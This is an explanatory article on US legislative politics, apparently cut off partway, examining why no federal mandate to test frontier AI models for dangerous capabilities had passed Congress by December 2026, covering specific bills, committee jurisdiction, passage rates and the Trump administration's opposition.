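# Why no US federal AI evaluation mandate has passed Congress

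## What a federal testing mandate would require and how far each bill got

A federal evaluation mandate is a US law that would require developers of advanced AI models to have the government or outside evaluators test them for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Dangerous capabilities include giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Dangerous behaviour includes deceiving the people who operate the model. Most proposals aim at frontier models, the most capable of their time, which bills often define by the amount of computation used to train them. Members of Congress have proposed such laws since 2023, but by early December 2026 none had been enacted or come to a floor vote in the House or the Senate.

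The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), S. 5616, gives the most detailed picture of how a mandate might work. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it with four other senators at the end of 2024. It would have required the Commerce Department to open an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office and design a standard evaluation within a year. The rules covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and were either general-purpose or built for fields such as biology and cyber operations. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have had to run the evaluation and send the office the results. The evaluation would have covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, measuring how much the model increased the danger beyond what a person could already do without it. Officials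 could then have opened a review of up to 90 days, graded the results against a standard rubric, and blocked the release if they found the safeguards insufficient. A developer whose release was blocked could have asked for another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce.

The bill fits the definition even though the developer would have run that test itself, because officials would have written the test, graded it and had the power to act on the result.

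The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the government run the testing. Developers would have to join an Energy Department testing programme before releasing an advanced system, or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Those who stayed out or withheld material could not release their systems, but those who took part could, even if their models did badly. A mandate can therefore require testing to inform the government without making release depend on the results.

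### What a mandate is not

Three other arrangements often pass for a mandate in public debate, and some bills mix them with one.

A testing mandate is most often confused with voluntary testing. The federal government already tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers, and no testing statute requires a company to hand a model over. A bill can also promote testing by outsiders without requiring it, as the U.S. Senate's VET AI Act did. It defined outside assurance as an independent evaluation under voluntary guidelines or voluntary industry standards.

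A law that requires safety plans makes a company publish a description of how it manages catastrophic risk. The law may also require an auditor to check whether the company follows its plan. This produces useful information about the company, but it may not establish what the model can do.

H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026, contains both kinds of duty. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), large developers would have to publish a risk framework and undergo a compliance audit every year. Very large ones would also have to retain a licensed outside assessor, who would report at least every six months on how well the company was containing catastrophic risk. The entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation, *Frontier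 Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), classifies the bill under testing requirements. That seems right, but the assessor would evaluate the developer's precautions, so the amount of hands-on model testing would depend heavily on the rules the Commerce Department later wrote.

Other bills would give the government or industry money or tools to test AI models without requiring developers to submit them. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), S. 4178, aimed to establish standards, metrics and evaluation tools. The TEST AI Act, S. 3162, dealt with facilities for testing AI systems.

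### The path from introduction to law

A proposal becomes a bill when a member of the House or Senate introduces it. Until then it has no number or assigned committee, and Congress can't vote on it. In 2026, several of the most discussed AI proposals were still drafts and outlines.

The bill is then referred, or assigned, to one or more committees, which usually must act before the full chamber does. A bill can go to several committees at once if its subject falls under more than one. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that H.R. 9925 was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, in addition, to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, for a period that the Speaker would set later.

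The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing, where witnesses testify, and whether to schedule a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on it. The chair does not have to do either, and most bills never get past committee. If the committee approves a bill, it reports the bill to the full chamber, where it goes on a calendar. The majority's leaders choose which bills on the calendar to take up.

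The House passes bills by simple majority, and its leaders tightly control the terms of debate. In the Senate, a minority can filibuster most bills, which then need 60 of 100 votes to end debate and reach a final vote. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if no senator objects, but a single objection returns it to the slower process.

Both chambers then have to approve the same text. This can happen quickly once a deal exists, as it did with an energy-permitting law in December 2026. The House accepted the Senate's amended version on 1 December, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *House Passes Permitting Reforms to Lower Costs and Unleash American Energy* (2026). President Trump signed it two days later, which the committee's chairman welcomed in *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026). If the president had vetoed the bill, Congress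 would have needed a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

Sponsors can avoid some of these stops by attaching their measure to a must-pass bill that Congress enacts nearly every year, such as the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The measure then advances with that bill, provided the people managing the bill agree to include it.

Unfinished bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress. A sponsor who wants to continue must reintroduce the bill and start again from committee referral. Pressure is greatest during the lame duck period, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January, when leaders have to choose which bills to pass before they lapse.

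In the 118th Congress, from January 2023 to January 2025, Republicans held the House, Democrats held the Senate, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president. In the 119th, which ends in January 2027, Republicans have held both chambers, and Donald Trump has been president since 20 January 2025. Testing bills stalled in both Congresses, so divided government cannot fully explain why none passed. Even with control of both chambers, Republicans needed votes from outside their party to overcome a Senate filibuster, because they began the 119th Congress with 53 senators and ending a filibuster takes 60.

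### The main proposals

S. 3312, the earliest of the bills, also went furthest. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican who has since become Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it in November 2023. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* lists risk assessments and certification for "critical-impact" systems among the headings of the bill's accountability title. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, but did not report it to the Senate until 18 December. Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* shows no action after that date, and the 118th Congress ended sixteen days later.

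Romney's bill, S. 5616, had even less time, because he introduced it on 19 December 2024, two weeks before leaving the Senate. It could hardly have been a serious attempt to legislate in that Congress and is better read as a proposal for the next one. Its sponsors had already published a framework, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan.

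Proposals multiplied in 2026. Obernolte and Trahan released a broad draft on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) mainly covered its preemption clause, under which federal law would displace state laws on the same matter. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced H.R. 9925, a narrower bill drawn from that draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the technical means to shut systems down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

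The range of proposals was widest in September. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and create a federal approval system for the advanced models that remained legal. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, noted that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Thune, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, were working on their own draft. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

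The table gives the furthest stage on record for each proposal as of early December 2026.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Chamber and committee | Furthest stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar, S. 3312 (2023) | Assess the risks of "critical-impact" systems and certify them | Senate: Commerce | Senate calendar, 18 December 2024; lapsed January 2025 | Congress Docket |
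| Romney–Reed–Moran–King, S. 5616 (2024) | Run a government-designed evaluation before release and submit the results | Senate: Commerce | Referral, 19 December 2024; lapsed January 2025 | U.S. Senate |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, S. 2938 (2025) | Take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release | Senate: Commerce | Referral, 29 September 2025 | U.S. Senate |
| Obernolte–Trahan, H.R. 9925 (draft June 2026, bill July 2026) | Publish a risk framework, undergo yearly audits and, if very large, retain a licensed outside assessor | House: Energy and Commerce; Science, Space, and Technology | Referral, 23 July 2026 | LegiScan |
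| Lieu–Moran, H.R. 9917 (2026) | Keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down a system | House | Introduction, 23 July 2026 | Steptoe |
| Sanders–Casar ban (2026) | Build no superintelligence, pause advanced development, and later obtain federal approval before deployment | Senate and House | Introduction, September 2026 | Cappelletti |
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft (2026) | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm and prove it on request | Senate: no referral | Unreleased draft; talks stalled in September 2026 | Everett and Gold |

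Not all seven are mandates in the strict sense. S. 5616 and S. 2938 plainly are. The Sanders–Casar approval system would amount to one, because the new agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage of their life, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. H.R. 9925 qualifies because of its outside assessors. The Lieu–Moran bill does not, because a company could satisfy it without testing what its model can do.

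The Senate draft centred on a duty of care, and senators were debating whether to let the Commerce Secretary ask companies for proof of compliance, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, also described a power to stop releases. Test results would be the obvious proof to ask for, but a right to demand evidence would not by itself require every frontier model to undergo an evaluation.

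None of the proposals that would require testing of frontier models has a recorded step beyond referral. S. 3312, the only bill in the table to clear a committee, matches a frontier testing mandate less closely because it was aimed at systems in high-stakes uses.

S. 3312's place on the calendar is little evidence of support for compulsion, because two bills that were not testing mandates were placed close to it. S. 3312 was number 723. The TEST AI Act was number 722, according to The Lobby News' *TEST AI Act of 2024*, and the Future of AI Innovation Act was number 725, according to The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. About two weeks of the Congress remained, and all three bills lapsed. The milder contents of the other two did not help them reach the floor.

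The 119th Congress was able to legislate on other AI issues, at least where the harm was familiar and the victims were easy to picture. As of 3 August 2026, Steptoe's selective list of AI legislation included one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on non-consensual sexual images, which Trump signed in May 2025. By then, the Senate had also passed a bill letting victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and the House had passed a package on children's online safety that included rules for chatbots.

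In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on catastrophic AI risk (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The 119th Congress is due to end in early January, so either proposal would realistically be taken up in the 120th.

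### Six explanations

There are six main explanations for why no mandate passed. Some observers blame Congress itself, where overlapping committees, the filibuster and a crowded calendar stop most bills whatever they contain. Others think the White House was decisive, because few Republicans would push binding rules on AI companies against a president of their own party. Some argue that sponsors tied testing to the preemption of state AI laws and so lost members who might have backed testing alone. Many advocates of regulation blame the industry's spending on lobbying and elections. It is also possible that the coalition of left-wing and right-wing critics of the AI companies agreed on the danger but on too little else to assemble a majority. Opponents of a mandate say Congress passed none because voluntary testing and existing law made one unnecessary.

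## The view that Congress's own structure is to blame

Several Democratic senators argued in the autumn of 2026 that Congress is poorly organised to deal with AI. On 28 September, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico asked the Senate's two party leaders for a bipartisan select committee, a special panel for a single subject. He complained that AI was moving faster than Congress's laws and oversight structures (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In November John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed the same idea in a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

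One of those candidates, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, replied with a plan for a joint House-Senate committee, because AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate. The week before, he had said that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

Congress assigns each committee a set of subjects, such as commerce, the courts or energy, and AI cuts across most of them. A broad AI bill may therefore need the consent of several chairs, any of whom can stop it by doing nothing. Political scientists call each stage where someone can stop a bill a veto point. Extra veto points make new laws rarer, but mainly when the people who control them disagree with the bill or with each other. A committee whose chair likes a bill may delay it by only a few weeks.

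A long list of committees with a claim on AI therefore proves little. If the structure of Congress is the main cause, testing bills should fail no matter who is president, milder AI bills should fail too, and bills should get stuck where jurisdictions overlap. The first two happened, but there is much less evidence of the third.

### Which committees have a claim on AI

Jurisdiction over AI is split among so many congressional committees that advocacy groups write guides to it for staff. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress Congressional Committees* (2025) starts with Senate Commerce, which covers interstate commerce and science policy. That committee also oversees the Federal Trade Commission and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. The table lists the main jurisdictional claims.

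| Committee | Its claim on AI | Where a testing mandate would touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Interstate commerce, technology policy, NIST | Duties on developers; CAISI's role as tester |
| Senate Judiciary | Courts, civil liability, antitrust | Lawsuits and penalties over untested models |
| Senate Energy and Natural Resources | Energy Department and its national laboratories | Testing at the laboratories |
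| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Organisation of federal agencies, homeland security | A new testing office; threats to infrastructure |
| Senate Armed Services | The Pentagon and the annual defense bill | Military models; a must-pass bill to attach a mandate to |
| House Energy and Commerce | Interstate commerce, consumer protection | Duties on developers |
| House Science, Space, and Technology | NIST and civilian research | Test methods and standards |
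| House Judiciary | Courts, civil liability, antitrust | Lawsuits and penalties over untested models |

Other committees also have claims to AI policy. Senate Banking, for example, handles export controls, including those on AI chips. At a hearing in June 2026, some of its members called for a markup of a bill to keep advanced chips from China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

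For the Senate, though, the table overstates the problem. Under Senate rules a bill normally goes to the one committee responsible for its main subject, and sending it to several is unusual. Thune and Klobuchar's S. 3312, Romney's S. 5616 and Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 all went to Commerce alone, so the Judiciary and Energy committees never had the chance to block them. S. 2938 went to Commerce even though both of its sponsors sit on Judiciary and its testing programme would have been in the Energy Department, which a third committee oversees.

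So a senator's testing bill depended mostly on one committee chair, who could decline to act on it or cancel a markup, as Cruz did in 2026. A bill drafted for a different committee would have gone to a chair with other priorities. At Homeland Security, for instance, Axios (2025) expected the incoming chair, Rand Paul, to focus on government waste.

Overlapping committee jurisdictions can still hinder a bill in the Senate without a formal referral. Senators on other committees can object when leaders try to pass the bill quickly, or ask for changes in exchange for their vote. There is little record of such bargaining, so the overlap may have mattered more than it appears from referrals alone.

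### H.R. 9925 and its two committees

The House does split bills between committees. The best available example is the Obernolte–Trahan bill, which went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. According to LegiScan, each was to consider only the provisions within its jurisdiction. Energy and Commerce would presumably take the duties on developers, and Science would take the provisions on standards and test methods.

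The two committees didn't have equal power over the bill. Energy and Commerce came first in the referral, which in House practice makes it the primary committee. If it approved the bill, the Speaker could give Science a deadline, after which Science would lose its hold on the bill. Science could therefore delay the bill and bargain over its own provisions, but of the two, only Energy and Commerce could hold up a bill for long if House leaders wanted it.

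LegiScan lists no action on the bill after the day it was referred. The bill never got far enough for the second committee to be an obstacle, so the multiple referral can't explain why it stopped.

House leaders also knew which committee should handle AI. In June 2026, Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, said he planned to look to Energy and Commerce and its chairman, Brett Guthrie, on AI, the Miami Herald reported. The committee had already shown it could move an AI bill when it approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on non-consensual sexual images, in April 2025. Trump signed the act the next month.

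House members can also force a bill out of committee and onto the floor, over the objections of the committee's chair and the Speaker, if 218 of them sign a discharge petition. They did so in November 2025 to get a vote on releasing the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. LegiScan lists six sponsors for H.R. 9925, three from each party. A bill can have far more supporters than sponsors, but nothing suggests that a House majority supported this one and was blocked by a committee.

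### The attempt of 2023 and 2024

The 118th Congress gives the structural view better support. Biden was president, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, made AI legislation a personal project, but Congress still passed no testing law.

Schumer started from much the same diagnosis that Luján and Van Hollen offered three years later. He announced a framework for AI legislation in June 2023 and led a group with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. That summer the group held three closed briefings for senators with academics, defense officials and other government officials. Rounds said the purpose was to make colleagues comfortable enough with AI that it was "not a boogeyman", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. Schumer expected every committee to contribute ideas from its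 own area.

Senators then heard from technology executives, researchers and advocates in nine closed meetings called "AI Insight Forums". On 15 May 2024, eleven months after Schumer's announcement, the four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a roadmap. They acknowledged that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee" and described their aim as complementing the usual committee process.

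The roadmap was a guide for committees writing their own bills, not a bill itself, The Washington Times (2024) explained. Its suggested priorities included children's safety online and a testing framework for self-driving vehicles. On frontier models, the senators asked committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release. Their most concrete request was for at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it, Jalonick (2024) reported. "Congress can't and won't solve every challenge AI presents today," Schumer said at the launch, as quoted in KPBS's *A bipartisan group of senators unveils a plan to tackle artificial intelligence* (2024).

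Schumer's group spent most of a year on a problem it blamed partly on jurisdiction being scattered across committees, then handed the work back to those committees. By then, less than eight months of the Congress remained, and a presidential election fell within that time.

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, blame the secrecy of the forums. In June 2023, they and the youth group Encode Justice wrote to Schumer to ask for public hearings and the release of the briefing materials. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that the forums gave executives extraordinary access and left no full public record. Hickok and Rotenberg say that, without public hearings, neither the press nor the public understood the proposals well enough to push for them.

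Their complaint about access is fair, but it overstates how much access affected the outcome. Other senators were holding public hearings at the time. At one of them, in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Judiciary subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley that the government should license powerful models. The hearing was widely reported and covered almost exactly this subject, but Congress still did not enact the idea. The forums probably did more damage by using up time than by restricting access.

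### What happened to the Thune–Klobuchar bill

The Senate Commerce Committee acted soon after the senators' invitation, though perhaps not because of it. On 31 July 2024 it approved S. 3312, which would require operators of "critical-impact" AI systems to assess those systems' risks. The bill's six original sponsors, three Democrats and three Republicans, all sat on the committee, according to Sen. Luján's office's *Luján, Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023).

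The committee approved other AI bills that summer. One was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The bill's sponsors included the committee's own chair, Maria Cantwell, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. The committee also approved the CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers access to computing, according to Sen. Heinrich's office.

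S. 3312 then sat for 140 days before the committee formally reported it on 18 December, which put it on the Senate's calendar with sixteen days left in that Congress. Bringing a contested bill to a vote in the Senate can take most of a week, and Democrats were using floor time to confirm judges before Trump took office.

A bill reported that late could realistically pass only by unanimous consent, which any senator could have refused, or as part of a larger year-end bill. It is unclear from the dates who was responsible for the delay. The committee may have been slow with its paperwork, or leaders may have told it there was no hurry because someone was going to object.

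Schumer also tried and failed to pass a package of AI measures before the Congress ended. Such a package could have avoided nearly every obstacle in this section, because party leaders negotiate it directly and can attach it to a bill that has to pass. According to Hickok and Rotenberg, Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from the negotiations; they add that the closed forums contributed to the failure. Schumer took part in the talks and had reason to blame others. But if he was even roughly right, the package failed because the parties disagreed, and reorganizing committees would not have saved it.

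Luján and Hickenlooper, the two senators who later asked for a select committee on AI, were original sponsors of S. 3312 and also sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act. Both bills got through the existing committee but died before reaching the floor, a stage at which a select committee would have been little help.

Reintroducing legislation was slow as well. Hickenlooper and three colleagues brought back the Future of AI Innovation Act more than a year into the next Congress (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership*, 2026), even though the bill is mild, has sponsors from both parties, and had already been approved by a committee once.

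Thune, the lead sponsor of S. 3312, became majority leader at the start of the 119th Congress in January 2025, which put him in charge of the Senate's floor. If scheduling had been the main barrier, his promotion should have removed it, but the Senate still held no vote on a testing bill. By September 2026, Thune and Cruz, the chair of Commerce, were the two people best placed to stop a bill in the Senate, and they were working on a draft of their own.

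### How often any bill becomes law

Most bills fail, so the failure of AI evaluation bills needs less explanation than it otherwise would. Each chamber numbers its bills in order, which gives a rough count of how many were introduced. In the 118th Congress, House bills ran past 10,500 and Senate bills past 5,600. Congress enacted 274 public laws, or about 1.7% of bills.

The figure is crude. It excludes joint resolutions from the number introduced, though a few became law. It counts a bill as a failure even if Congress copied its text into another bill that passed. It also gives a law naming a post office the same weight as one reorganising an industry, which probably makes an ambitious bill's odds look better than they are.

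Four of the proposals introduced since 2023 would impose a testing mandate on frontier models: S. 5616, S. 2938, H.R. 9925 and the Sanders–Casar ban. If each had the average bill's 1.7% chance of becoming law, and their outcomes were independent, the probability that all four would fail would be 0.983⁴, or about 93%. It would take around 175 such bills for the chance of none passing to fall to 5%. Real bills aren't independent, since the same leaders and the same president decide on all of them, and H.R. 9925 and the Sanders–Casar ban still have a few weeks left, but it isn't surprising that four bills have produced no law.

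Counting AI bills in general is harder, because the total depends on which bills count. A count of every bill that mentions AI includes the annual defense acts, which became law in the 118th Congress with AI provisions. If only bills that put duties on private AI developers count, that Congress enacted none. Hickok and Rotenberg list failed bills on deceptive AI in elections, disclosure in political advertising, high-risk systems and personal data. For the 119th, the TAKE IT DOWN Act was the only enacted law on Steptoe's selective list in August 2026. The narrow count is the better comparison for a testing mandate, and by that count AI bills of every kind normally failed.

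The low share of bills that pass supports the structural view, since committees, the filibuster and a full calendar can explain why almost any bill fails. The view's main weakness is that obstacles common to almost every bill can't explain which ones succeed. The TAKE IT DOWN Act went through the same Congress, with the same committee system and 60-vote rule, so something other than structure must explain why it passed and an AI evaluation mandate didn't.

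### Whether a select committee would help

The senators who blame the structure of Congress disagree about how to fix it. Gallego wants a bipartisan Senate select committee from the start of the next Congress, with subpoena power and a duty to produce "actionable legislative recommendations", according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Hickenlooper's letter also suggests a Senate select committee, to "complement the work of our other relevant committees". Van Hollen proposes a joint committee that would examine the risks with outside experts and try to develop bipartisan bills. He would also revive the Office of Technology Assessment, a body of technical advisers that Congress closed in 1995. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, also argues for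 a joint committee, as a response to the automation of AI research.

In late November, as Democrats prepared to take over the Senate, they were still debating how to regulate AI quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January.

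That approach differs from Van Hollen's, and its appeal to the chairs is easy to see. A senator may wait many years to lead a committee, and a new panel on the most prominent issue of the day would take hearings, attention and perhaps bills from several existing committees. Hickenlooper's word "complement" looks like an attempt to reassure the chairs. On the Republican side, Cruz has backed a federal commission on AI ethics that would advise Congress, according to News From The States. Such a commission would leave the committees' powers alone.

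The proposed panels differ in size and membership, but the most important question for a testing mandate is whether the panel could report legislation directly to the full chamber. If it can't, every existing veto point remains. The panel would write a recommendation, a senator would turn it into a bill, and the bill would go to Commerce. Gallego's version appears to work this way. Hickenlooper asks for a committee with "power and resources" without defining the power, and Van Hollen speaks of developing legislation, which could mean reporting bills or only recommending them.

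Congress has given some special committees power over legislation but not others. In 2007, over the objections of Energy and Commerce chair John Dingell, the House created a select committee on global warming with no power to report bills. The climate bill the House passed two years later came from Energy and Commerce. In 2002, by contrast, the House gave a select committee on homeland security real authority. A dozen standing committees had a few weeks to send in recommendations, the select committee put together the final text, and the House passed it in July, the month after its introduction. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had full legislative power over a dangerous technology and reported bills to both chambers from the 1940s until 1977.

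The House has already tried the weaker model on AI. In 2024 it set up a bipartisan task force led by Obernolte and Lieu, with members from across the committees of jurisdiction, according to a statement that Vote Smart reproduces. The task force could study and recommend, and it published a long report that December. A year later, House Democrats set up their own commission. Its ex officio co-chairs were the senior Democrats on Science and on Energy and Commerce, according to Rep. Lofgren's office (2025), so it at least brought those two committees' leaders together. In June 2026 Lieu, another co-chair, was promising a framework by the end of the year.

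Neither body led to a single agreed bill. On 23 July 2026, the two former leaders of the bipartisan task force introduced separate bills, Obernolte's on outside assessment and Lieu's on shutdown controls. They knew each other's views well by then, so a lack of coordination is unlikely to be the reason.

An advisory panel could still be useful. Its hearings could give Congress the public record that Hickok and Rotenberg found lacking in 2023, and its staff could learn enough about model testing to write a workable bill. It could also subpoena test results that companies would rather keep private, although existing committees can already do that. However, committee chairs might treat the panel as a reason to wait, as the Senate waited for Schumer's roadmap.

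A panel with power to report bills would do more, since it could send a testing mandate to the floor even if the Commerce chair were reluctant. But it would not affect the filibuster. According to Hickenlooper's letter, Democrats could hold up to 56 seats in the new Senate, so even a bill from the ideal committee would need at least four more votes to reach a final vote.

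## The view that White House opposition decided it

On this view, the 2024 election decided the outcome, because the president could veto a testing mandate even if it had the 60 votes needed to get through the Senate. Trump ran on a Republican platform that promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and his administration has resisted binding federal testing rules for AI developers ever since.

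Congress never sent Trump a testing bill to veto, so his opposition could have decided the outcome only by keeping Republican leaders from bringing one to a vote.

### What the election changed

Before Trump returned to office, the federal government had part of a mandate. In October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Biden told the Commerce Department to make developers report what powerful models they were training, how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm (Federal Register, 2023). The duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold Romney's bill later used. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such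 as DNA.

Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, the order required developers to report the results of any tests they had run for certain dangers, including helping people obtain biological weapons, exploiting software flaws and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report. The order fell short of a full evaluation mandate because it compelled disclosure more than testing.

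Biden's AI order was also easy to undo, because a president can revoke a predecessor's order without Congress. Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda, and Biden's AI order was the 59th on the list. Trump's stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation, not AI.

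Trump gave his AI-specific reasons three days later in a new order. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and described some existing policies as barriers to innovation (Federal Register, 2025). It told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed the new policy. Agencies were to grant exemptions until any delayed changes took effect. According to CIO Dive, Trump considered the reporting duty overly burdensome and did not replace it.

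A testing bill became harder to propose after January 2025. Under Biden, a sponsor could present it as the next step from an existing federal requirement, but now the sponsor would be asking Republicans to restore and extend a requirement their president had just abolished.

The administration kept testing models, however. In June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became CAISI, which the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Much of the institute's work continued under the new name, which dropped the word "safety". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would still write guidance and evaluate models, and NIST (2025) described it as the industry's main contact in government for testing. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*,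 saw the change as a sign of bipartisan support for the institute's core mission.

Under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI continued to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks in partnership with their developers. A year later, the administration set up a voluntary framework for early access to new models through an order that expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The administration therefore disagreed with the sponsors of testing bills mostly about whether testing should be mandatory.

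### The administration's reasons

Vice President JD Vance made the fullest early case against excessive AI regulation at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reported that he told the audience he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He hoped to see a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's discussions, according to Dmitracova, in *Excessive regulation could ‘kill’ AI industry, JD Vance tells government leaders*. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technologies without prior approval.

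Vance also argued that early restrictions would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a company with thousands of employees can afford a compliance department, while a start-up may have to spend money it needs for research. Large companies also have staff who can advise officials on drafting the rules and steer them towards methods the companies already use. Vance suggested that officials should consider whom regulation would help when a big AI company asks for it.

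The other worry was adoption. The Action Plan identified slow uptake, especially in large, established organisations, as a bottleneck to getting the benefits of AI. A hospital or bank that does not know next year's rules has a reason to put off buying AI tools. In September 2026 Trump also argued that any slowdown would throw away the country's lead over China (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

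The argument about incumbents is strong against broad rules but weaker against the bills Congress had before it. Romney's S. 5616 would have placed no requirements on a start-up that never trained a model with 10^26 operations. It would have burdened the largest developers and challengers about to join them, and only the challengers fit Vance's description. The adoption argument applies more directly, because a review of up to 90 days before release would have kept some models from customers for months.

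### How a president stops a bill without vetoing it

Congressional leaders choose which bills get a vote, and they try to avoid votes that split their own party. Republican Speakers have often followed an informal rule, named after former Speaker Dennis Hastert, against bringing up bills that most House Republicans oppose. A testing mandate might have passed the House with votes from nearly all Democrats and a few dozen Republicans. That would be close to the worst result for a Republican Speaker, because Republicans who voted yes would anger the president, those who voted no would seem careless about a danger that worries many voters, and the president would probably veto the bill anyway.

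A member of Congress who backs a bill the president will veto takes a political risk without getting a law. The risk is greater for Republicans, because Trump has often supported primary challengers against those who cross him. So members wait for a signal from the White House before committing themselves.

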